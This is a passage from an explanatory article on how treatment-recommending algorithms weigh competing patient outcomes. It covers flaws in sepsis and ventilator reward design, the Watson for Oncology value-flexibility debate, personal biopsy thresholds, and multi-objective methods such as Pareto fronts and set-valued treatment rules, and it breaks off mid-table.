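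A single lasting drop in SOFA score earns the bonus six times, for a total of 18 points, because each of the six hours before the drop meets the condition. That total is nearly as large as the penalty for a death. Vaidya also objects that reinforcement learning already counts future rewards, so a bonus based on scores several hours ahead counts some improvements twice. The list has no penalty for a rising score, so a patient whose score goes down, up and down again can earn the bonus for both drops. The missing penalty also means that the bonus doesn't qualify as harmless shaping.

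Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. Starting it therefore tends to earn two of the bonuses almost directly, whether or not the patient benefits. Kalimouttou and colleagues have a medical argument for using less norepinephrine, which can strain the heart. But the reward has no term for vasopressin's own side effects, which may partly explain why the system recommended the drug so widely.

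A questionable reward can still produce a good policy. The researchers compared deaths directly as well as points, and estimated that their rule did better than doctors on each component of the reward, including mortality. They found that three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate rises above 4, were associated with more deaths. Vaidya is "generally enthusiastic" about testing such a system at the bedside with a human checking its decisions.

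However, the result depends on the settings. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every component the same weight. According to The Bottom Line, this test equalised only the components other than death. If so, it mainly removed SOFA's threefold advantage. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Significance also disappeared when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, a choice that has little to do with values. The loss of significance doesn't show that the new policies were worse, since the estimates may only have become less precise. But a hospital that disagreed with the original weights couldn't rely on the original odds ratio of 0.81.

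### Time off the ventilator

Survival can be a poor measure of a treatment when other factors also affect whether a patient lives. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument about mechanical ventilation in *IntelliLung*. A ventilator keeps patients alive but can injure their lungs, and longer use raises the risk of infection and a weakened diaphragm. The team worked with clinicians in a European project to design a system that recommends six ventilator settings every hour. They trained and tested it on data from 12,572 patients in Europe and the United States.

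The hourly reward has three parts. The first is a score between 0 and 1 for keeping seven measurements within ranges that clinicians considered safe. Blood acidity, carbon dioxide and three measures of oxygen each have a weight of 2, while blood pressure and heart rate each have a weight of 1. The score is the combined weight of the measurements in range divided by 12, the combined weight of all seven.

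Oxygen therefore accounts for half of the score. Two of the three measures are both of arterial oxygen saturation, which staff can measure from a blood sample or with a skin sensor. The developers may have wanted oxygen to count that much, but this isn't obvious from the individual weights of 1 and 2. The ranges are also all-or-nothing. The safe range for blood pH is 7.3 to 7.45, so a pH of 7.29 loses as many points as a life-threatening 6.9.

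The second part subtracts 1 point every hour. The range score can't exceed 1, so the first two parts never add up to more than zero, and the system can't earn points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator.

The third part depends on ventilator-free days, a common measure in clinical trials. For a patient who survives, the score is usually 28 minus the days spent on the ventilator. Researchers disagree about how to score patients who come off the ventilator and then die. Some give them zero, while Yousuf and colleagues count the days between leaving the ventilator and death, as the table shows.

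| Patient | IntelliLung's count | Count with zero for any death by day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days on the ventilator, alive on day 28 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 days on the ventilator, dies on day 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Dies on the ventilator | 0 | 0 |

The developers wanted to distinguish patients who die on the ventilator from those who get off it. That makes sense if the aim is to judge ventilator settings, because a patient who dies two weeks after coming off may have died of something else. But the first two patients in the table then count as equal, and most people would much rather be the first.

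The two patients' total rewards can still differ, because the system receives the third part for every hour on the ventilator. The hourly amount is the same for both patients, but the survivor is on the ventilator for 13 days and the other patient for 5. If both spend the same share of time within the safe ranges, the survivor's total is lower when the three parts add up to less than zero in a typical hour, and higher when they add up to more than zero. The sign of that sum depends on a multiplier for ventilator-free days, which the developers treat as a setting to tune. They estimated an average total of −8.83 for clinicians' treatment, which suggests that the sum was negative in a typical hour.

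Yousuf and colleagues compared this reward with one that combined the safe ranges with 100 points for survival and −100 for death. They checked whether the systems gave higher values to stays in which patients spent more time within the safe ranges. The correlation was 0.37 with ventilator-free days but 0.04 with the large reward for survival, so the safe ranges had almost no influence in the second case even though they were still in the formula. This shows that the reward with ventilator-free days balances its terms better, but it doesn't show that patients would do better under it. The team plans a study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland.

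### What happens when researchers change the weights

Dutch researchers tested different reward weights for models that choose ventilator settings, using data from 1,118 intensive care admissions during the covid-19 pandemic. One part of the reward scored gas exchange in the lungs during treatment, and the other scored the final outcome, which combined death, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. The researchers set the relative weight of the two parts to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and trained 69,120 models with various technical settings. Each model produced two policies, one of them restricted to small changes in treatment.

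Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under the weighting used to train them. When the researchers scored these policies under the other five weightings, 44% did poorly. They recommend rejecting such policies because they don't generalise. That is sensible if a policy only fits quirks in the data. But a policy for patients who care most about survival needn't score well under weights that favour something else, so the test could discard the right policy for some patients.

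Luo and colleagues held the weights within each reward fixed and compared three rewards for sepsis, which were survival only, the SOFA and lactate formula, and NEWS2. They tested five reinforcement learning and imitation programs for choosing doses and five naive rules, such as always giving the maximum dose. They applied nine performance measures to these ten methods under each reward, in 13 groups of patients and with five repetitions, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

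The top-ranked method depended on the reward. In the full test group, a standard algorithm ranked first most often under NEWS2, and a more conservative one did under the survival reward. Under the SOFA and lactate reward, a program that imitated doctors ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. A developer who tested only one reward could therefore recommend an algorithm that ranks below imitation under another.

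*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023) compares seven rewards built from different sets of diagnostic criteria for sepsis. The resulting policies had estimated mortality rates from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. One set of criteria gave the worst result on its own and the best when combined with another. At face value, the choice of reward would determine whether patients died more or less often under the system than under clinicians.

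A patient would want to know whether a different reward would change her dose. To find out, researchers can keep the records and algorithm the same, change only the reward, and compare the recommended doses before estimating which policy is better. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses such a design to compare rewards like Luo and colleagues' three with one learned from clinical notes.

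### What the weights can't explain

Some odd recommendations would persist under any sensible weights. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports that programs trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many died. With hardly any untreated cases to compare, the programs estimated that withholding treatment might be better. A larger penalty for death wouldn't correct this and could make it worse, because the programs link those deaths to treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found the same bias against aggressive treatment and attributed it to confounding, because sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often.

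Off-policy evaluation may then fail to catch the mistake. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains why a policy of never treating critical patients can get a high score. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critical patients, so importance sampling gives nearly all of those who died a weight close to zero, and their negative rewards barely affect the estimate. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that researchers have obtained high estimates for a "zero-drug" policy with the same methods that others use to justify their systems.

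Luo and colleagues saw a similar failure. Under the NEWS2 reward, one common estimator gave random dosing a score of −3.84, better than the doctors' −4.39. They conclude that the estimator is unreliable, since nobody expects random doses to beat experienced clinicians. The size of such errors also depended on the reward. With 15 or 100 points at stake at the end of a stay, the largest errors were concentrated among the patients with the highest estimated values. The smoother NEWS2 reward didn't show this pattern. Changing the weights can therefore change both what a policy is trained to do and how accurately researchers can measure its performance.

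Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, separated the two effects more carefully. He trained systems to choose drugs that prevent further clots after a stroke, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry and 14 versions of the reward. The standard version was based on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) through 5 (severe disability) to 6 (death). It subtracts a sixth of a point for each step on the scale and a further 0.3 for death, and adds 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. A full recovery is worth 0.1, severe disability −0.83 and death −1.3. Measured from full recovery, severe disability is exactly two-thirds as bad as death, though many patients would put that ratio higher or lower.

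Rhee's main finding doesn't depend on that ratio. He estimated how much better than the doctors each policy would do, in points of reward.

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| With the penalty, after subtracting each patient's expected outcome | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

For the last row, Rhee used the patients' condition on arrival to predict both their outcome and their chance of early deterioration, then based the reward only on how much better or worse they did than predicted. Most of the apparent gain disappeared. For outcomes measured after a year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero.

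The adjustment subtracts numbers that are fixed before treatment starts. By the same reasoning as for reward shaping, this shouldn't change which drug is best for a patient or how much better one policy is than another. If the estimated gain disappears anyway, the original estimate was probably measuring how sick the patients were. Rhee also points out that the shaping guarantee doesn't protect against confounding in the reward. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by his conservative estimate, but that is too little to change the conclusion. Even the highest three-month gain was only about 6% of the smallest difference that doctors consider important.

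The E-value, a common check, would have missed the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The OVISS study had an E-value of 1.46, so a factor with fairly modest links to both could account for its lower mortality. One candidate, which Kalimouttou and colleagues mention, is closer attention from doctors who start vasopressin early. Rhee's second reward had an approximate E-value of 18.37, so only an unrecorded factor with very strong links could explain the result away. But his confounder was the severity of the stroke, which the E-value doesn't cover because it was recorded, and which affected the estimate through the reward.

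His study is a limited guide to other treatments. Nearly all the data about a patient stayed the same between the two decisions, which left little for a sequential method to learn, and the hospitals already followed guidelines closely. But the study shows that a team can try many rewards, find one that yields a low p-value, and still have no evidence that its policy helps patients.

One response is to consider only rewards that the data can test. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020) look for rewards whose policies can be evaluated with confidence and perform not much worse than past practice, and they apply the idea to weaning patients off ventilators. This guards against reckless policies, but it can exclude a weight that patients would choose because doctors have rarely acted on it.

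*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design, rather than algorithm design, is holding the field back. Its authors want researchers to benchmark and publish reward functions and to get credit for them as research in their own right. Benchmarks could expose a lactate term that rewards a spike, or a survival bonus that favours a slow death, but they couldn't determine whether severe disability is two-thirds as bad as death, because that depends on the person who would have to live with it.

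## Should each patient set the trade-off?

If the right weight for severe disability depends on who must live with it, it makes sense to let each patient choose that weight. Bioethicists have debated this since 2019, when Rosalind McDougall of the University of Melbourne criticised a cancer system that applied the same values to everyone.

### A ranking by survival

The system was Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It took details such as tumour stage and test results from a patient's record, searched more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks, and drew on training by the centre's oncologists. It gave the doctor a ranked list of treatments, coloured green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. Doctors could look up side effects such as vomiting and anaemia, but the system based its ranking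 on disease-free survival, or how long patients live without the cancer returning.

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), McDougall objects that this goal came from the system's makers. One patient with a terminal illness may want more chemotherapy and another may want comfort, but Watson would rank their options identically. She also objects that the value was hidden. Nothing prompted the doctor or patient to notice that the ranking depended on a value, so they could easily mistake the top treatment for the correct answer. She fears a return to paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor who knows best.

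A defender of Watson can reply that the patient is free to discuss the list and choose an amber treatment. McDougall thinks this brings in the patient's values too late, because they should shape the ranking itself. A patient who wants an amber treatment has to argue for it, whereas another patient with the same illness finds her preferred treatment at the top of the list.

McDougall proposes a value-flexible system instead, which would find out what a patient cares about and rank the treatments accordingly. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, an established method in which designers identify the values of the people a technology affects and turn them into technical requirements. Designers using that method mostly look for values that a community shares, but cancer patients often disagree about what matters. She also thinks that software that needs to know a patient's goals could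 prompt doctors to ask about them, which many rarely do.

Whether Watson was paternalistic depends partly on the definition. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against her expressed preference, and it calls Watson paternalistic. But Watson's list of treatments doesn't override anyone's preference, since the patient can refuse every treatment on it. The charge fits better if doctors treat the green options as settled and never ask patients what they prefer.

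### Advice or decision?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He objects, among other things, that Watson is only machine learning and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it is. This objection has little bearing on the weights, because a simple spreadsheet could also rank treatments by survival.

He also argues that software can handle far more information about a patient than an overworked oncologist can, so it is well suited to taking the patient's wishes into account. McDougall could accept this argument, since the software it describes is close to what she wants built.

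Their real disagreement is about what doctors delegate to the software. Di Nucci says that Watson gives evidence-based advice, and that the doctor and patient then make the decision. In his view, respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in preparing the advice. If doctors pressure patients too much by how they present options, he thinks they did so before computers. He suggests that including the patient's point of view could be the greater danger, because it would make the advice opaque and "not purely medical".

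That last argument assumes that a ranking by survival is purely medical. Although the survival estimates are medical, choosing to rank by survival rather than comfort is a value judgment. His worry about opacity is harder to dismiss, because a ranking alone mixes forecasts with value weights. A system could address this by showing the forecasts separately.

McDougall answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she had never predicted an apocalypse and had described both risks and opportunities. Di Nucci later moved towards her position. In *Ethics of medical AI* (2020), he, Jensen and Tupasela write that IBM's choice of disease-free survival made one contested goal the new default. They warn that companies may favour such goals because software can easily compute them. They also argue that answering a patient's question about a treatment with "It was Watson's first choice"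 may be worse than answering "It's my first choice", because the patient can at least challenge the oncologist in front of her.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, offer a way to test part of this dispute, using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between making one's own decision (decisional autonomy) and being able to act on it (practical autonomy). They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. On this account, a ranking can interfere with the patient's choice even when it leaves every treatment available.

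To estimate the effect, they propose measuring value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. For example, researchers could show some patients a list of treatments ranked by survival and others the same list in random order. If the first group more often chose treatments that conflicted with their stated goals, that would be evidence for McDougall's concern. If the groups did equally well, Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision would look stronger. The test depends on patients being able to say what matters to them.

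### Personal thresholds in breast screening

Cancer treatments differ in many ways, but screening involves a simpler trade-off between missed cancers and needless follow-up. The philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the engineer Abhinav Jha argued in a 2022 commentary that no single decision threshold suits everyone. Suppose software estimates a 6% chance of cancer from a mammogram. A woman who thinks a missed cancer is 30 times as bad as a needless biopsy has a threshold of about 3% and should have the biopsy, while a woman who thinks it is 9 times as bad has a threshold of 10% and should not.

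The commentary compares six ways to organise screening, which it calls decision pathways.

| Pathway | What the software provides | Who applies the patient's values | Doctor's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of cancer | Doctor | Reads the image and recommends |
| B | Recommendation tailored to the patient | Software | Reads the image and accepts or overrules |
| C | Probability of cancer | Nobody | Reads the image and recommends |
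| D | Recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nobody | Reads the image and accepts or overrules |
| E | Recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nobody | None |
| F | Recommendation tailored to the patient | Software | None |

The team recommends further research on A and B. Pathway C shows that giving the doctor a probability isn't enough, because she may apply her own threshold without asking the patient.

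In pathways A and B, the patient fills in a risk-value questionnaire before or at the time of screening. The idea comes from finance, where advisers ask clients how much they agree with statements about risky investments. A patient might rate how much she agrees that she would rather risk surgical complications to treat a benign tumour than risk missing a cancerous one. The questionnaire would also cover overdiagnosis (finding a cancer that would never have caused harm) and how much she values extra years of life at different levels of health.

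Answers like these don't directly yield a threshold. A woman who agrees with the statement about surgery might accept five needless operations to catch one cancer, or fifty. Someone has to turn her agreement into a ratio, which is another value judgement. Asking for the threshold itself may be no better. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the commentary, suggests 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. If the next step is a biopsy, a 90% threshold means that a needless biopsy is nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Few patients, even those averse to treatment, would say that about a biopsy.

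The evidence that patients want such a system is weak. *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021) covered members of groups affiliated with three American universities. Most were comfortable with some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a doctor or program might hide uncertainty from them or handle it without considering their values. Washington University in St. Louis (2022), where two of the team work, calls the survey small. People who join advocacy groups are probably more engaged than the average patient, and the respondents were reacting to hypothetical arrangements rather than ones they had used.

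The demand for a human reader has wider support. RSNA's *Patients Support AI as Radiologist Backup in Screening Mammography* describes a large survey in which fewer than 5% of respondents were comfortable with AI alone reading their mammogram. But a patient can want a radiologist to check her scan without wanting to set a threshold.

### Can a questionnaire capture what patients want?

The commentary itself raises several practical objections. Patients' answers may depend on wording. For example, a woman might choose differently if the question describes cancers caught rather than cancers missed. Many people have never heard of overdiagnosis, so they can't weigh it against a missed cancer. Others have no settled preference, and a form that requires an answer may record one they made up on the spot.

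Birch and his co-authors reply that designers should test the questionnaire with patients, explain the concepts first and let people decline to answer. They would also let a patient override her profile. For example, a woman who normally dreads false alarms may want to be cautious after her sister has been diagnosed. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes building profiles from advance directives and surveys of patients' values, then using real-time feedback to adapt them when circumstances change.

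Doctors may also ignore the profile because they lack training or because a fixed threshold is easier to use. Pathway B makes this less likely, since the software applies the patient's values before the doctor sees a recommendation. But a bare recommendation raises Di Nucci's worry, because the doctor can't separate the patient's values from the evidence. Pathway A keeps them apart but relies on the doctor to combine them. A screen that showed both the probability and the patient's threshold, such as 6% and 3%, would have most of the advantages of both pathways. Showing a range when the estimate is uncertain would also help. If the chance of cancer could be from 2% to 11%, neither a threshold of 3% nor one of 10% settles what to do.

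Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, doubt that any questionnaire would be adequate for treatment decisions. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter's birth. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life years recommends palliative care. Alice would accept moderate discomfort to reach the birth, but perhaps not severe discomfort, and chemotherapy would be of little use to her if she died in the fifth month anyway. Separate weights for survival and comfort can't express these conditions. A questionnaire short enough to use would leave out what she cares about most, because there are too many such conditions to cover.

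They also argue that matching the treatment to the patient's values wouldn't be enough. Suppose a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years says, "Trust me," and picks the treatment that suits her values. She has good reason to believe him, but he has still taken over a decision that was hers. To avoid this, he has to explain how the treatment fits her priorities.

Their proposal, which they call Justifiable AI, is hypothetical. One program recommends a treatment and a second, probably a language model, generates reasons that could support it. The second program might state that chemotherapy would add only six months and cause moderate discomfort. The doctor checks the medical claims, Alice replies that six months is exactly what she needs, and they reject the recommendation. One weakness is that the reasons needn't be the ones behind the recommendation, so a fluent argument could persuade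 a patient to accept a treatment that the first program chose for different reasons. The proposal works in Alice's case mainly because it gives her a forecast in terms she can use, and a table of months and side effects might do that too.

The objection is much stronger against value-flexible treatment rankings than against personal screening thresholds. A threshold needs only one ratio, and a patient can revise it in a short conversation. A choice between several kinds of chemotherapy involves many outcomes, and how much she values each one depends on the others.

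### When other people are affected

McDougall's case concerns a patient choosing her own cancer treatment, where most of the benefits and harms are hers. In principle, each patient's own weights can settle such decisions, among the treatments doctors are willing to offer. But patients' choices can affect others indirectly. If thousands of women chose a 3% threshold for a biopsy, clinics would fill up and women with more suspicious scans might wait longer. A screening service could deal with this by letting patients choose within limits.

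Patients can't each set the weights in the score that allocates donor livers, because the national list needs a single rule. If they could, each would do best by putting all the weight on the criterion where she scored highest. The most urgent patient would choose urgency, and the youngest would choose years of life gained. A patient's values still affect whether she accepts an organ, and officials can consult many patients when choosing the common weights.

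Antibiotics raise a different problem, because a hospital may have plenty of them and still have reason to refuse. Each course encourages resistant bacteria, which can later infect other people. In the earlier formula for thresholds, B was the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. Let E be the expected harm to others from a course of antibiotics, whether or not the patient needed it. Treatment is then worthwhile overall when

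pB − (1 − p)H − E > 0

which rearranges to

p > (H + E) / (H + B)

With B at 9 and H at 1, a patient who considers only herself has a threshold of 10%. Counting an E of 1 raises the threshold to 20%. If she has a 15% chance of a bacterial infection, she would therefore want the drug, although the total expected harm exceeds the benefit. For a patient who could die without treatment, B might be 99, and E then raises the threshold only from 1% to 2%.

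The patient can reasonably set B and H, since she would suffer from the infection or the side effects. She has no special authority over E, because resistance harms strangers, yet a fully value-flexible system would let her set it to zero. A system for prescribing antibiotics could instead combine personal weights for her own outcomes with a common weight for resistance.

### Why there has to be a default

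Even when a decision affects only the patient, she may be unable or unwilling to set the weights. Many patients in intensive care are unconscious or sedated, and their relatives may not know what these patients would want. Others decline the questionnaire or have no opinion. The software still needs a threshold, and Birch and his co-authors accept that it must have a sensible default.

A default threshold based on the average patient's preference depends on what is averaged. Suppose 60 of 100 women think a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and 40 think it is 49 times as bad. Their personal thresholds for a biopsy are a 10% and a 2% chance of cancer, respectively. Averaging the ratios gives 25, which corresponds to a threshold of about 3.8%, while averaging the thresholds gives 6.8%. A woman with a 5% chance of cancer who hasn't answered the questionnaire would get a biopsy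 if the default were 3.8%, but not if it were 6.8% or the majority's 10%.

The women's answers can't show which default is best. Averaging the ratios gives more influence to people who strongly fear a missed cancer, while using the majority's threshold ignores how strongly the minority feels. Designers could instead favour the error that is easier to correct. That would usually mean a low threshold, since most people recover from a biopsy, but it would also lead to more overdiagnosis. They could also set no default and require the doctor to enter a number, but then the patient's threshold would depend on which doctor she saw.

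A default chosen in one place may also fit badly elsewhere. Di Nucci and colleagues cite a study in Thailand in which Watson's green or amber options included the local oncologists' choice in 83% of cases. The study attributed part of the disagreement to Thai doctors' preference for non-American guidelines, especially for stomach cancer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) finds that language models also have defaults, which differ between models before a patient has stated any preference.

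Telling patients about a default gives them a chance to object, but it doesn't justify the default. Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that requiring doctors to tell patients when they use such software could help hospitals and developers avoid responsibility for tools they should have fixed or never used. A notice that a program ranks treatments by survival could have the same effect if it left a frightened patient to work out what the ranking omits.

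If the software reports a probability, a hospital can change the default threshold by editing one number. That isn't possible with a sepsis system whose developers combined survival, organ failure and lactate into a single reward before training. A patient who would weigh those outcomes differently needs a policy trained with different weights, or an algorithm that keeps the outcomes separate until she chooses.

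## How can an algorithm keep competing goals apart?

Scalarisation means combining several goals into one number, usually by a weighted sum. Most of the treatment systems described so far do this, but an algorithm can instead estimate results for each goal separately and weigh them later.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

In this invented example, three treatments for a chronic illness each have scores out of 10 for symptom relief and daily functioning.

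| Treatment | Symptom relief | Functioning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 |

If w is the weight on relief and 1 − w the weight on functioning, the totals are

A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

C: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w

A beats B when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. C beats A only when w is below 1/2 and beats B only when w is above 2/3. No weight meets both conditions, so C never has the highest weighted sum.

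Yet neither A nor B is better than C on both goals. All three treatments are on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. A patient may have a good reason to want C. Suppose she would lose her job if her functioning fell below 5, and otherwise wants as much relief as possible. That rules out A, and C gives more relief than B. But even if her doctor tries every possible weight, the software will never suggest C, and it won't show them that it left out an option.

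The weighted sum rules out C because a mixture of A and B does better on average. If a hospital gave A to a third of its patients and B to the rest, average relief would be 6, the same as with C, and average functioning would be about 5.7 instead of 5. A hospital that cared only about averages could reasonably drop C, but the patient with the job would get either A or B, not the average.

The weighted sum can choose C if the scores reflect how much this patient values each level of functioning. It currently treats each point of functioning as equally valuable, but for her the drop from 5 to 3 is much worse than the drop from 7 to 5. If she values functioning levels of 3, 5 and 7 at 0, 6 and 7, then C comes out best for any weight between 1/2 and 3/4. To make this change, someone has to know about her job before calculating the scores.

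Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give a similar example. Two extreme treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1) on two goals, and a moderate one scores (4.9, 4.9). No weighted sum ranks the moderate treatment first, because its scores fall just below (5, 5), the average of the two extremes. They argue that software should show all three and let the user decide. They would also like to keep a fourth treatment that scores (4.6, 4.6). It is worse than the moderate one on both goals, so it is not on the Pareto front, but the difference is small enough that cost or an allergy could matter more.

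### A range of weights for each treatment

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, keep the weighted sum of goals but don't fix the weight. For a patient in a given condition, they calculate the range of weights for which each treatment is best. The calculation can use data from a trial in which doctors made two treatment decisions for each patient.

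1. Start with the last decision. Fit one regression that predicts relief from the patient's condition and treatment, and another that predicts functioning.
2. For each treatment, plot the weighted total as the weight on relief goes from 0 to 1. The result is always a straight line. In the example above, A's line rises from 3 to 8 and B's falls from 7 to 5.
3. Find the highest line at each weight. The recommendation changes wherever one line overtakes another, as A overtakes B at 4/7.
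4. Go back to the first decision. The value of a first treatment includes the best result that can follow it, which depends on the weight. Collect the switching points for all the patients in the data and fit the regressions again at each one. Between neighbouring switching points the predictions are straight lines, so no further fitting is necessary. Then repeat steps 2 and 3.

The method covers every possible weight with a limited number of calculations. Trying weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on instead could miss a treatment that is best only within a narrow range of weights. A poster on an earlier version, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, reports a test with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions. The test produced about 3,000 switching points, against a theoretical maximum of 15 million, and took under seven seconds.

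The poster also suggests how to explain a range to a patient. A doctor could recommend one treatment to any patient who would give up as much as 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of functioning. In the invented example, A suits a patient who would give up 4 points of functioning for 3 points of symptom relief.

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month American trial of drugs for schizophrenia. The trial assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs. Patients who stopped the first drug, because it didn't work or had intolerable side effects, could then receive another at random. Several of the drugs cause serious weight gain, so the researchers balanced symptoms against body mass index. The table shows the results for a patient with median symptoms.

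| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only body weight counts | Best in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | One of these two |
| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Risperidone for middling weights |
| Second drug, after the first failed | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (analysed together) | Clozapine for most weights |

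In this analysis, perphenazine and quetiapine were never the best first drug, whatever the patient's symptoms and weights. When Lizotte and colleagues added quality of life as a third goal, each of the five drugs was best for some combination of symptoms and weights. They suggest that hospitals could use such results to decide which drugs to stock. However, as this example shows, a hospital could drop a useful drug if its analysts had left out a goal.

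The width of a range also means little by itself. The researchers measured both outcomes in percentiles, so equal weights meant trading one percentile of symptoms for one of body mass index. When they multiplied the body mass index score by 50, the same drugs were best in the same order, but the ranges for two of the three drugs shrank almost to nothing. A drug that is best over 60% of the scale therefore doesn't necessarily suit 60% of patients. An exchange rate in points, like the one on the poster, is easier for a patient to understand than a weight such as 0.57, if she knows what a point is.

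The analysis doesn't show how uncertain the switching points are, and it doesn't correct for missing data. It also assumes that a patient weighs the goals the same way throughout. Lizotte and Laber object that patients often change their minds after experiencing a drug's side effects. Their later method keeps the predictions for each goal separate at every decision, so a patient can weigh the goals afresh each time.

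Another way to allow for different weights is to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, then calculate a new policy from it whenever the weights change. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) points out that doctors may want a model simple enough to inspect, but that a simple model can't predict everything well. If its developers train it to produce good decisions under one reward, such as a reward for avoiding low blood pressure, it may predict blood pressure accurately and other outcomes badly. A policy calculated from it could then recommend poor treatments in palliative care, where side effects may matter more than a drug's effectiveness.

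Sharma and colleagues train the model to work well on average over a range of weights for the competing goals that clinicians consider reasonable, while still requiring good results under the original weights. In tests on simulators and real records of patients with low blood pressure, this produced better decisions under new weights than training for a single reward. But clinicians have to choose the range, and the method doesn't guarantee good results for a patient whose weights fall outside it.

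### Recommending more than one treatment

In *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) try to avoid weights. For each outcome, they ask only how large a difference would justify changing a patient's treatment if everything else stayed the same. Their rule recommends a single treatment if it is better by at least that much on one outcome and not worse by that much on the other. Otherwise it recommends both treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient.

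They also used the CATIE data, with a threshold of 5 percentile points for both symptoms and body mass index. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, they compared olanzapine with the other three drugs as a group. For a typical patient, their model predicted that olanzapine would be about 6.5 points better for symptoms and 8 points worse for weight. Both differences exceeded the threshold, and the rule recommended both options to every patient.

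For 56 patients whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was about 19 points better for symptoms and only 2 points worse for weight. The rule recommended clozapine alone for most of them. In roughly the slimmest quarter of patients, the predicted harm to weight passed 5 points, and the rule recommended both options.

Thresholds are easier to ask about than weights, but choosing them also settles some trade-offs between goals. If the threshold for weight had been 10 points, the rule would have recommended only olanzapine to the patients who had stopped because of side effects, even though it made their weight worse. The rule also ignores the size of a difference once it passes the threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, a slim patient still has to choose when a drug gains 19 points on one goal and loses just over 5 on another, though many people would find that choice easy. If the drug gains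 5 points and loses 4.9, the rule recommends only that drug.

Longer treatment makes the sets of recommended drugs larger, because the best first drug depends on what the patient and doctor choose later. Laber and colleagues' program found 61,659 rules that doctors might follow in choosing the second drug, and it recommends any first drug that does well under at least one of them. This keeps options open, but the recommendations don't help a doctor much if they include every drug.

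### Effective antibiotics and resistance

Doctors usually have to choose an antibiotic for a woman with a urinary tract infection before the laboratory results arrive. Broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill more kinds of bacteria, are more likely to work but encourage resistance. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studied this choice with 15,806 urine samples from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested every sample against the same four antibiotics, two of them broad-spectrum, so the researchers knew which drugs would have worked against the bacteria, including those the doctor hadn't prescribed. Researchers who study sepsis don't have this advantage.

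They trained their policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 later samples. Each of their three methods produced a series of policies with different trade-offs, and the results were similar across methods. The table compares the doctors with two policies from the method that learns directly which drug to choose.

| | Ineffective antibiotic | Broad-spectrum antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
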